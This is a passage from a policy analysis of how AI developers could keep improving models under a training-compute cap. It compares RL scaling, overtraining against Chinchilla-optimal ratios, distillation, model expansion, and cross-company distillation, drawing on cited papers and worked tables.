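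There were exceptions, mostly where the original model rarely succeeded. On a planning task called BoxNet, RL raised one model's success rate from 3.8 to 9.9 percent on a single try, and from 34 to 51 percent within 1,024 tries. Cheng and colleagues sorted that model's answers to 240 questions by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after RL, but about 13 percent of the new answers used a strategy that didn't appear in the original model's 16 answers to the same question. A larger sample from the original model might have included those strategies.

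Training on math didn't reliably help with other tasks. After the two models trained on the same math problems, their scores on many other tasks moved in opposite directions. The runs were short, at 200 rounds, and Khatri and colleagues cite work in which longer training led a small model to new kinds of solution. Frontier developers also train on a much wider range of tasks. Still, a developer can't assume that RL on checkable problems will improve capabilities as broadly as lower pretraining loss tends to.

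### Pricing RL against pretraining

Ord makes the most pessimistic estimate of RL's returns, based on charts OpenAI published with its reasoning models. On AIME, a math competition, 100 times as much inference compute raised o1's score from about 20 to 80 percent, while 100 times as much RL compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. Because gains on these charts are roughly proportional to the logarithm of compute, going from 20 to 80 percent with RL alone would take about 10,000 times as much RL compute. OpenAI's later chart for o3 fits this estimate, showing a rise from about 26 to 88 percent with 10,000 times as much RL compute.

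Ord combines this with older estimates that using 1,000 times the inference compute improves performance about as much as using 100 times the pretraining compute. Because RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same gain, matching 100 times the pretraining compute would take a million times the RL compute, or 1,000 times for each factor of 10 in pretraining.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, warns that the 10,000-fold figure depends on slopes read from a few data points, and that OpenAI had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while it was a small part of the budget. RL methods have improved since. In Khatri and colleagues' tests, which were at much smaller scale, their best method had more than twice the slope of an older standard one. Epoch AI also points out that RL lets models do some tasks that they couldn't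 do before with any amount of inference, which an exchange rate between RL and inference compute can't account for.

The table applies these estimates to the running example. It shows how much RL compute the capped developer would need to make up for the gap in pretraining, as a multiple of an uncapped developer's RL compute. The last column assumes that better methods have doubled the slope, which would make RL as effective as inference.

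| Year | Gap in pretraining compute | RL needed at Ord's rate | RL needed at twice the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 8 | 512 | 23 |
| 5 | 32 | 33,000 | 180 |

At Ord's rate, the capped developer would have to multiply its RL compute by 8 every year, even if uncapped developers stopped increasing theirs. Epoch AI puts growth in total compute capacity at only 2.6-fold a year. At twice the slope, the developer would need 2.8-fold growth, which is nearly possible, but uncapped developers would keep increasing their RL compute too. These calculations also assume that gains continue at the same slope, whereas Khatri and colleagues' curves flatten.

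### The share of compute going to RL

Poor returns didn't matter much at first, because RL used little compute compared with pretraining. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025, used 100,000 GPU-hours for RL, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75 percent of its pretraining compute. OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold from o1 to o3. If o1's RL used 1 percent as much compute as its pretraining, as in Ord's illustration, a tenfold increase would have raised total training compute by only about 9 percent.

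xAI went furthest in public. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reports the company's statement that Grok 4 used ten times as much RL compute as Grok 3. Ord reads a chart from Grok 4's launch in July 2025 as showing about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. If the chart measures chip time, RL's share of the FLOP would be lower. In November 2025, Ord guessed that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hadn't quite reached equal shares but were probably close.

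Companies that build on someone else's pretrained model can put much more compute into post-training than went into pretraining. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. DataCamp, as cited by Digital Applied (2026), estimates that about 85 percent of the total compute for the final model went into Cursor's own post-training. The estimate comes from outside Cursor, and some of that compute may have gone to continued pretraining on code, which Cursor had used for Composer 2.

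Post-training has kept getting more expensive. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) says that complete frontier post-training is quickly moving out of reach for groups with fewer resources, much as pretraining had by early 2023.

Once RL and pretraining use equal amounts of compute, another tenfold increase in RL makes the whole training run 5.5 times as large. In the running example, a developer that splits its year-0 run of 10^26 FLOP equally would need 5.5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the cap counts RL, the developer has to wait until year 3 to do this. If the cap doesn't count RL, the developer needs only the chips. By Ord's estimate, however, the extra RL would make up for little more than a twofold gap in pretraining, which is the gap after one year.

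### Did RL bring only a one-time gain?

On one view, RL sped up progress only because its budget started near zero. Developers could increase it by factors of ten without adding much to the total cost, but they can't do that again now that RL is a large share of that cost. Progress would then return to its earlier pace, from a higher level. Ord takes roughly this view, expecting at most another jump or two from cheap increases after GPT-5. The opposing view is that better methods and new tasks can keep RL improving models for years, even on an existing base model.

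OpenAI's recent history comes close to a test. According to SemiAnalysis, the company used the GPT-4o base model for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so post-training alone drove 18 months of gains. A cap strict enough to stop pretraining growth would put a developer in much the same position. On the public ECI, OpenAI's scores rose as follows:

| Model | Release | Public ECI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
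| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.3 | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 14.0 in 7 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | 146.8 | 4.5 in 4 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 3.2 in 4 months |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 150.3 | 0.3 in 3 months |

The gains got smaller, as the one-time view predicts, but OpenAI still added 8 points in the 11 months after o1, compared with only 2.5 in the 14 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The scores are uncertain by several points, so the last few steps are weak evidence, and all of them include the effect of longer reasoning. The RL budget was also growing very fast in this period, and a developer starting a cap in late 2026 wouldn't have that advantage.

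Capability trends across companies fit a lasting speed-up better than a brief jump. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve by how well each predicted later results. On three of four measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with the reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. These three measures lean toward math and programming, where RL works best. The fourth, a machine-learning test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI can't separate the effect of RL from that of the longer reasoning introduced with it, and the data cover too little time to show whether the faster pace ends when RL budgets stop catching up.

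In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the forum user nostalgebraist argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up only once. OpenAI's rate of improvement on the ECI roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Many people attribute Anthropic's speed-up to AI coding agents that help with research, but nostalgebraist suspects it came from large-scale RL, which Anthropic adopted later than OpenAI. If so, a company gets this boost only once, but it raises the rate of progress, and OpenAI's faster rate lasted for some time.

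Progress stayed fast in 2026, but this doesn't show whether RL's gains have shrunk, because pretraining improved too. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed 13 OpenAI models for the evaluation group METR and found that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. RL may have contributed as much as before, or better pretraining may have made up for shrinking gains from RL.

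Cursor improved Composer 2.5 over Composer 2 by using more training, harder tasks and new learning methods on the same Kimi K2.5 base. An existing base can evidently support more than one generation of improvement. Cursor is nevertheless working with SpaceXAI to train its next model, which is much larger, from scratch with ten times the total compute.

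## Training smaller models on more data

Longer reasoning and RL both use a lot of tokens, and a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP to generate each one. A developer can therefore reduce the compute needed for both by training a smaller model. To keep the smaller model capable, the developer trains it on more data than would make the best use of the training compute. This is called overtraining. An overtrained model usually keeps improving with more data, but it improves less than a larger model would have with the same training compute.

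### The Chinchilla formula

The standard way to find the ideal split comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. A simple formula describes the loss these models reached:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model trained on infinite data, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss from having too little data. The constants A, B, a and b come from fitting the formula to the training runs.

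Training compute is about 6ND, so on a fixed budget, doubling the model's size means halving its data. A very small model has too little capacity to make use of its data, while a very large one sees too little data. The best size is somewhere in between. Suppose the developer makes the model 1 percent larger and cuts the data by 1 percent. A/N^a then shrinks by about a hundredth of a times its value, and B/D^b grows by about a hundredth of b times its value. At the best split these changes cancel out:

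a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

Combining this with C = 6ND makes the best N proportional to C^(b/(a+b)) and the best D proportional to C^(a/(a+b)). The two exponents are nearly equal, so model size and data should both grow roughly with the square root of compute. The usual rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter.

DeepMind tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used the same compute as the company's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and a quarter of the data, and beat it on a wide range of tests. Developers had been making their models much too large for the compute they used. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that GPT-3 and Gopher were trained on only one or two tokens per parameter.

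### Four ways to spend 10^26 FLOP

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the published constants fit DeepMind's data poorly, partly because the fitting procedure had stopped too early. They reconstructed 240 of the data points from a chart and refitted the formula:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The table applies this formula to the year-0 limit in the running example. It assumes a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. The fifth column shows how much compute a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter would need to reach the same loss.

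| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Loss | Compute for the same loss at 20:1 | FLOP per generated token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 913 billion | 18 trillion | 20 | 1.880 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.8 × 10^12 |
| 456 billion | 37 trillion | 80 | 1.882 | 8.0 × 10^25 | 9.1 × 10^11 |
| 228 billion | 73 trillion | 320 | 1.889 | 4.7 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^11 |
| 114 billion | 146 trillion | 1,280 | 1.900 | 2.2 × 10^25 | 2.3 × 10^11 |

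(The exact optimum is closer to 16 tokens per parameter, but the loss there is almost the same as at 20.)

The 228-billion-parameter model takes a quarter as much compute per token to run as the 913-billion-parameter one. Its loss is only 0.009 higher, but losing about half the training budget would raise loss by the same amount. Halving the larger model once is equivalent to losing only about a fifth of the budget, because the curve of loss against model size is nearly flat around its minimum.

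These figures extrapolate a long way, since the largest model in DeepMind's fit had 16 billion parameters. With the original constants, the 228-billion-parameter model would have a slightly lower loss than the larger one. The penalty could also be bigger than the table shows. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) found that formulas fitted at ordinary ratios of tokens to parameters overestimate how much extra data helps at extreme ratios. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) found that fits based on only one or a few ratios predict new runs poorly, although the models it tested had at most 77 million parameters.

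### Cheaper tokens, weaker model

Overtraining lowers capability per training FLOP but reduces the compute needed for inference. Generating 73 trillion tokens with the 228-billion-parameter model instead of the 913-billion-parameter one would save 10^26 FLOP, as much as the whole training run. The smaller model can also answer faster, which helps when a long chain of reasoning has to run one step at a time.

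A smaller model also needs less compute for RL. Generating a rollout and training on it takes about 8N FLOP per token, so 10 trillion tokens of rollouts would take 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP with the larger model and 1.8 × 10^25 with the smaller one. If the cap counts RL, the smaller model leaves much more of the allowance for pretraining. But Khatri and colleagues found that a larger model can improve more from the same amount of RL compute.

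Sardana and colleagues calculated when overtraining saves compute overall. They held the loss fixed and minimized total compute for training and inference, 6ND + 2N × (tokens processed in use), where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Suppose a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal 30-billion-parameter model and expects it to process 10 trillion tokens in use. They estimate that training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much data would cut total compute by 28 percent.

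But that plan takes 29 percent more training compute, so a developer already at the cap can't use it. To match the 913-billion-parameter model in the table, the 228-billion-parameter one would need about 500 trillion tokens and 7 × 10^26 FLOP, which the cap wouldn't allow until year 3. Until then, the developer could train a smaller model on more data to make inference cheaper, but that model would be weaker.

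Ord and Ruiloba Portilla estimated exchange rates between inference and training compute, which give a rough idea of whether this is worthwhile. At those rates, the 228-billion-parameter model would need 2 to 5 times as many tokens per task to make up for its weaker training. It can generate 4 times as many for the same compute, so it is worthwhile at most of the rates but not the worst one. The 456-billion-parameter model would need at most 1.6 times as many tokens and can generate twice as many, so it is worthwhile at all of them. The 114-billion-parameter model is never the best choice. This suggests a ratio between 80 and 320 tokens per parameter for tasks where generating more tokens keeps helping.

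A cap makes overtraining more valuable if the developer turns to inference for further gains and doesn't have enough chips for it. If the developer gets chips faster than it can use them, training compute is the scarcer resource, and the developer should use its allowance to get the lowest possible loss.

Overtraining is also a one-time gain. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models at different ratios of tokens to parameters. As compute grew, the part of the loss above the floor fell at about the same rate at every ratio. This let them predict the loss of a model trained at 32 times the usual ratio from experiments that used 300 times less compute. The similar rates also mean that a developer training at 320 tokens per parameter gives up roughly the same share of its training compute every year.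 In return, running the model takes about a quarter as much compute per token as it would at 20 tokens per parameter, but this saving doesn't grow as the gap with uncapped developers does.

### Many attempts by a small model

Roberts and colleagues argue for much more extreme overtraining. They looked for the best combination of model size, training data and number of attempts under separate fixed budgets for training and inference. In one comparison, they trained models with 2.56 × 10^19 FLOP and set an inference budget that allows about one attempt by a 901-million-parameter model or 27 attempts by a 37-million-parameter model.

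On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the 37-million-parameter model, trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter, found the right answer at least once in 49.9 percent of cases, compared with 27.3 percent for the best compute-optimal model. Overtrained models outperformed compute-optimal ones on all eight tasks. Roberts and colleagues tested fine-tuning on three of these tasks, and overtrained models still did better, though the best ratio of tokens to parameters was somewhat lower.

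However, this scoring counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, so it assumes a perfect way to check answers, which most work doesn't have. The models were also tiny, and on some tasks even the winning model was right less than 2 percent of the time. For a frontier developer, the result supports training smaller models for problems with checkable answers, but it doesn't establish how much smaller they should be.

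### Damage during fine-tuning

Overtraining can also make a model harder to improve after pretraining. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, to follow instructions, starting from versions saved at different points in its pretraining. The version trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion before fine-tuning, but afterwards it was over 2 percent worse on several benchmarks and performed about as well as a version with half as much pretraining.

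Their explanation is that as pretraining continues, a parameter change of the same size destroys more of what the model has learned, even if the change is random noise. Eventually the extra damage outweighs the benefit of more pretraining.

For OLMo-1B, the decline began at around 2,500 tokens per parameter. Springer and colleagues didn't find it in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, or roughly 430 per parameter. If the decline depends on this ratio, the example model's 320 tokens per parameter may be safe, but nobody has established that for models of its size. Springer and colleagues also didn't test RL, which now makes up much of post-training.

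Developers may be able to avoid much of the damage. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, trace it to the common practice of shrinking the learning steps as pretraining goes on. This leaves the model in a "sharp" region, where small changes to the parameters raise the loss a lot. They also found that models forget less when developers fine-tune them with small steps.

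In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) tried steering a model toward flatter regions of the loss landscape instead. They took a 1-billion-parameter model that had already seen 4 trillion tokens and trained it on another 50 billion with a method that penalizes sharpness. Compared with a model given the same extra data with the standard method, it forgot 31 percent less after fine-tuning on math and degraded 40 percent less when its parameters were stored at 4-bit precision, a common way to make inference cheaper. The extra training used only a small part of the total training compute, so the damage looks more like an engineering problem than a fixed limit on overtraining.

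### Current open models

Developers already overtrain heavily without a cap. An August 2025 analysis in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that the ratio of training data to active parameters had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, and that recent models had about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. Most of the largest open models are now mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small share of their parameters (the active parameters) for each token.

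The table combines figures from Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter*, the *synthetic pretraining tracker* (a personal web page that covers models up to February 2026), and DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per total parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 20 |
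| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 22 | 400 |
| Qwen3 32B (2025) | 32 billion | 32 billion | 36 trillion | 1,125 | 1,125 |
| GLM-5 (2026) | 744 billion | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 38 | 710 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 21 | 670 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 113 | 2,460 |

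For mixture-of-experts models, neither tokens per total parameter nor tokens per active parameter is directly comparable with the 20:1 rule, which comes from dense models. The active parameters largely determine the compute per token, but the inactive ones still store information. DeepSeek-V4-Pro looks almost compute-optimal when all its parameters are counted and extremely overtrained when only the active ones are. Qwen3 32B is easier to compare with the rule because it is dense, so it uses all its parameters for every token. The smallest model in its family, with 0.6 billion parameters, was trained on 60,000 tokens per parameter.

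The two DeepSeek-V4 models, Flash and Pro, show what a developer gives up by choosing a smaller model. Flash has about a quarter of Pro's active parameters and took about a quarter of the training compute. DeepSeek reports that Flash gets comparable results on reasoning tasks when it has a larger thinking budget, but does worse on the hardest agent tasks and on tests of knowledge, where more thinking can't recover facts that the model never stored.

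Since overtraining is already standard practice, a capped developer would gain only by overtraining more than it would have without the cap. The leading closed developers don't publish their ratios of training data to parameters, so it is hard to say how much further they could go.

### The supply of data

The 228-billion-parameter model in the example needs 73 trillion training tokens. The largest training set in the *synthetic pretraining tracker* has about 40 trillion tokens and was used for Meta's Llama 4 Scout. With 40 trillion tokens and 10^26 FLOP, a developer could train a dense model of about 417 billion parameters, at 96 tokens per parameter. To train a smaller model on more tokens with the same compute, it would have to find more data, repeat what it has, or increase the supply in other ways, such as generating synthetic text.

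Repetition works up to a point. The Chinchilla formula assumes that the model sees every token only once. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) describes an earlier extension in which each further pass over the same data is worth less than the one before:

effective data = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

A fitted constant, R*, sets how quickly repeated data loses its value. With a hypothetical R* of 15, one extra pass over the data is worth 97 percent as much as the same amount of new data, but no number of passes can make the data worth more than 16 times the unique tokens. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) finds that mixture-of-experts models, the architecture that most large open models now use, overfit more to repeated data than dense models do, so they may benefit less from repetition.

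A cap postpones the data shortage. At 20 tokens per parameter, an uncapped developer in the running example would need 146 trillion tokens by year 3, while a capped one would need 52 trillion. If both could get 146 trillion, the capped developer could train a model an eighth the size of the uncapped developer's, at 160 tokens per parameter, and generating each token would take an eighth as much compute.

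## Distillation and reuse of existing models

Overtraining improves a small model by giving it more data. A developer that already has a strong model can also use it as a teacher for a smaller or newer model, the student. This method, called distillation, lets a developer under the cap benefit from compute that someone has already used.

### Probabilities or text

In one form of distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. Suppose a training text says that the capital of Australia is Canberra. In ordinary pretraining, the model learns only that the next word was "Canberra". A teacher might give Canberra 90 percent, Sydney 7 percent and Melbourne 2 percent, and the student trains to reproduce all of these numbers. Its loss for that token is

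−Σ p(v) log q(v)

where p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The student learns more from each token because it also sees which wrong answers are nearly right. However, the developer needs the teacher's full output and has to run the teacher over all the training text.

In the other form of distillation, the teacher writes text and the student trains on it like any other text. Each token carries less information, but anyone who can send the teacher questions can use this method, and the developer can remove wrong answers before training.

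DeepSeek used the second form with R1, its reasoning model of January 2025. R1 has 671 billion parameters, and as *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) notes, its students were as small as 1.5 billion. DeepSeek fine-tuned existing Qwen models on about 800,000 examples, mostly worked solutions, and reported these scores on the 2024 AIME math competition:

| Model | AIME 2024 score (percent) |
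|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 |
| 32-billion-parameter student | 72.6 |
| 14-billion-parameter student | 69.7 |
| 7-billion-parameter student | 55.5 |
| 1.5-billion-parameter student | 28.9 |
| 32-billion-parameter model trained with RL instead | 47.0 |

The 32-billion-parameter model improved far more from training on R1's solutions than from training on its own attempts. Training on R1's solutions also took little compute. If each example had 5,000 tokens, one pass over the data would take about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of the year-0 limit in the running example.

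### Paying for the teacher

Training the student is only part of the compute that distillation requires. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) worked out when distillation is worth the total compute. They trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, training the students to match the teachers' probabilities.

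Their formula predicts the student's loss as the teacher's loss plus a gap that shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more tokens, much as in the Chinchilla formula. The gap also depends on how the teacher's loss compares with the loss the student could have reached through ordinary training. The teacher's size and training data affect the student's loss only through the teacher's loss. The formula fits the results to within about 1 percent.

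A better teacher helps at first, but beyond some point it makes the student worse, because its predictions become too hard for the student to imitate well. Busbridge and colleagues call this the capacity gap.

Distillation requires compute to train the student, run the teacher over the student's data, and train the teacher. Suppose a 100-billion-parameter student learns from a 500-billion-parameter teacher, and each is trained on 33 trillion tokens. Training the student takes 2 × 10^25 FLOP, running the teacher takes 3.3 × 10^25, and training the teacher takes 10^26. Even if the teacher's training is not counted, running the teacher takes more compute than training the student, unless the developer stores the teacher's output probabilities and reuses them for several students.

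Busbridge and colleagues counted the compute used to train the teacher, run it and train the student. On that basis, ordinary training always produced a better model of the chosen size than training a teacher for a single student. Distillation did better only if the teacher already existed or had other uses, and only up to a certain amount of student compute, which was higher for larger students. With enough compute or data, ordinary training matched distillation.

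Developers under a cap could easily meet the first condition, since they already have models trained before it. But the gain may be small. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 50 billion tokens with 24 different teachers. One of the best teachers was a model of the same size trained on six times as much data. It raised the student's accuracy by 4.3 percent, about as much as ordinary training on 60 percent more tokens would have. Running the teacher added a third to the compute, so the net gain in compute efficiency was roughly 20 percent. An 8-billion-parameter teacher raised accuracy by the same amount, but running it would have more than doubled the compute.

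Distillation looks better when data is the scarce input, and its benefit varies a lot between model families. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, students closed 88 percent of the loss gap between an ordinary model and the teacher in the OLMo-2 family, but only 17 percent in the older Pythia family.

### Distillation compared with RL

A newer method, on-policy distillation, has the student write its own answers while the teacher provides its probabilities for every token. The student therefore gets feedback on the mistakes it actually makes, thousands of times per answer. RL gives feedback only once per answer, so on-policy distillation should be much more efficient.

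Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO*, found that it usually isn't. They compared the two methods at equal FLOP on students with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. RL generally won when the teacher was a separate, stronger model, even on problems that the student almost never solved and the teacher usually did. On a coding test, RL brought one student to 46.4 percent. With a 32-billion-parameter teacher, the same student peaked at 28.7 percent after more than 100 times as much compute. Students of such teachers also tended to write longer and longer answers, which made training more expensive. (Using one attempt per problem instead of eight let distillation win on math, but not on code.)

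But when the teacher was a copy of the student that had already gone through RL, the student matched the copy's math score with a fiftieth of the compute that RL had used. This is useful for combining several copies, each trained with RL in a different field, but not for reproducing a single copy the developer already has. Liu and colleagues combined a math specialist and a coding specialist into one model, using an extra 5.2 percent of the compute spent on the specialists. Training and combining the specialists took 42 percent less compute than training one model on both fields at once to the same performance. With four fields, it took about 32 percent less.

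DeepSeek-V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 use this recipe, so it is already part of normal practice in late 2026. A cap would give developers another reason to use it, because they could split one large RL run into several smaller ones. That would help only if the law didn't add the specialists' compute together.

### Starting from old weights

A developer can also keep the old model's parameters. The simplest way is to continue training the model, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI did for 18 months with GPT-4o's base model.

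If the cap doubles each year and the law counts only new compute, continuing from old weights gives a model less than twice the training compute a new model could receive. Suppose the developer in the running example trains the same model further every year and uses the full allowance each time. By year 3 the model has received 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 units of 10^26 FLOP, while a new model could have received 8. The ratio approaches two in later years, but the advantage is smaller if the old training loses some of its value. If the law also counts the old compute, continuing from old weights gives no advantage in FLOP.

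In model expansion, the developer adds parameters to a trained model and then trains the enlarged model. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) cites studies in which this saved 20 to 76 percent of the compute, equivalent to having 1.25 to 4 times as much. In one comparison, the enlarged model used about half the compute of an ordinary model to reach the same performance, and training the small starting model took 1 percent of the total compute. Most of these studies used models far smaller than today's, so the savings at the frontier could be quite different.

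An old model can also help start the RL of a new one, which would otherwise fail many times before succeeding at anything. In kickstarting, the new model imitates one or more old ones early on but can surpass them later. Pistillo and Villalobos cite an experiment in which a kickstarted model needed about a tenth as many steps to match one trained from scratch, and ended up 42 percent better. In related work on "reincarnating" earlier RL models, the saving was 10- to 15-fold for matching the old model but only 2- to 5-fold for surpassing it. The second range is more relevant to developers trying to advance the frontier. Both results predate large-scale RL on language models.

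### Can a student pass its teacher?

Distillation can do more than spread existing capabilities, because students sometimes outperform their teachers. Busbridge and colleagues saw this in a few of their runs, although their formula always gives the student a higher loss than the teacher. Lu and Liu found that even a teacher with fewer than half the student's parameters, trained on less data, raised the student's accuracy by 1.3 percent over ordinary training. Under a cap, last year's model can therefore still help improve this year's. However, small teachers made the largest student worse at predicting text like its training data.

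Several 2026 papers report students that beat larger teachers. In *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter student averaged 76.1 percent on six benchmarks, most of them math competitions, while its 30-billion-parameter teacher averaged 73.8 percent. But the teacher uses only about 3 billion parameters per token, so the student did not take less compute to run. With ordinary on-policy distillation, the same student scored below the teacher. In *Dr. OPD* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter student trained with a modified method also beat a 4-billion-parameter teacher in math, while the ordinary method left it well below the teacher.

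*Beyond the Teacher* (2026) describes student models that overtook larger teachers on agent tasks partway through training, then lost much of their lead. The paper's explanation is that imitating the teacher first corrects the student's weak decisions, but continued imitation also gradually trains out good decisions that the teacher would not have made. A developer could stop training at the peak, but would need a method other than imitation to improve the student further.

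Same-size teachers give similar results. *A Stronger Teacher Within* (2026) built a teacher out of the student model itself, and most students scored slightly higher than their teachers, for example 36.2 percent versus 35.3 percent on math. Liu and colleagues found a much larger gap in one case, where the student scored 51 percent and the teacher 40 percent, and they don't know why.

These results come mostly from small models and narrow tests, and a student that outperforms its teacher may still be weaker than the developer's best model. Developers can outperform the teacher more reliably by improving its answers before training the student on them. For example, if a teacher solves a problem 5 percent of the time and the developer can check the answers, the developer can train the student on only the correct ones, which are better than the teacher's typical work.

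### Turning long reasoning into quick answers

A developer can repeat that last step. It has a model use a lot of inference compute to solve hard problems, trains a successor to give the answers directly, and then has the successor do the same on even harder problems. In his essay for Forethought, Ord calls this iterated distillation and amplification, where amplification is the heavy use of inference and distillation is training the new model on the results. If the loop works, the gains from inference accumulate, because each round starts from a better model.

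AlphaGo Zero's training followed this pattern, using search for amplification. After 36 hours, its best model with search was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After three days, it beat that version by 100 games to none. It stopped improving after 40 days and 29 million games, with a rating of 5,185, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. Without search, the final model was rated 3,055, about the level of a human professional. Distillation had therefore moved much skill into the model, but the model still needed search to reach its full strength.

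For language models, Ord suggests starting with a model like GPT-4o, amplifying it with long reasoning, and training a new model to reach the same answers without writing out the reasoning. If the hypothetical 500-billion-parameter model spends a million tokens on each of a million problems, that takes 10^24 FLOP. If the final answers are 1,000 tokens long, training on them takes only 3 × 10^21 FLOP, about a three-hundredth as much. Nearly all the compute is inference, which a cap would exclude if it counted only the new model's training.

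Ord says it isn't at all clear that this would work for language models. The gains might level off quickly, each step might take too long, or developers might need years of engineering to get past the obstacles. Each new model might also need many more parameters to absorb what the previous one worked out. That would be especially serious under a cap, because a larger model needs a larger training run. A model can probably compress its reasoning only so far, since it does a fixed amount of arithmetic per token and some problems need a long calculation.

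Like repeated sampling, the loop needs a reliable way to check answers. On tasks that lack one, such as writing an essay or a research plan, a successor may simply learn its predecessor's mistakes more thoroughly.

RL on checkable problems is already a version of this loop. Khatri and colleagues found ceilings in RL performance, which suggests that gains from the loop will level off too, unless the developer keeps finding harder problems and better methods.

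### Teachers from before the cap and from abroad

If a cap starts below the training compute of existing models, developers can use some of those models as unusually strong teachers. In the running example, the limit stays below Grok 4's training compute until year 3. Before then, xAI could use Grok 4 to teach models that fit under the limit. After that, xAI could train new models with more compute than Grok 4 used, so the advantage would mostly be gone.

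Distillation between companies mainly helps those that are behind. Anthropic says in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that frontier developers routinely distill their own models into cheaper versions. It accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic later attributed another 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*.

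Those roughly 150 million exchanges are about 190 times the number of examples DeepSeek used to train smaller models on R1's outputs, which is more than enough for post-training. But at a hypothetical 2,000 tokens each, they would total 300 billion tokens, about 1 percent of what developers now use for pretraining. An outside company also sees only the model's text, not the probabilities it assigns to each token. The company can copy ways of reasoning and using tools, but it still has to pretrain a good model of its own.

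American security agencies think distillation matters more than that. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) describe distillation as the core of six named Chinese companies' development strategy, and say it greatly shortens development and lowers its cost. The details call for caution, because the agencies' list of models that DeepSeek used for R1 and V3 includes several released after R1, such as GPT-5. Anthropic, for its part, has a commercial interest in presenting its competitors' progress as copied. Nobody has published a measurement of how much weaker the Chinese models would be without distillation.

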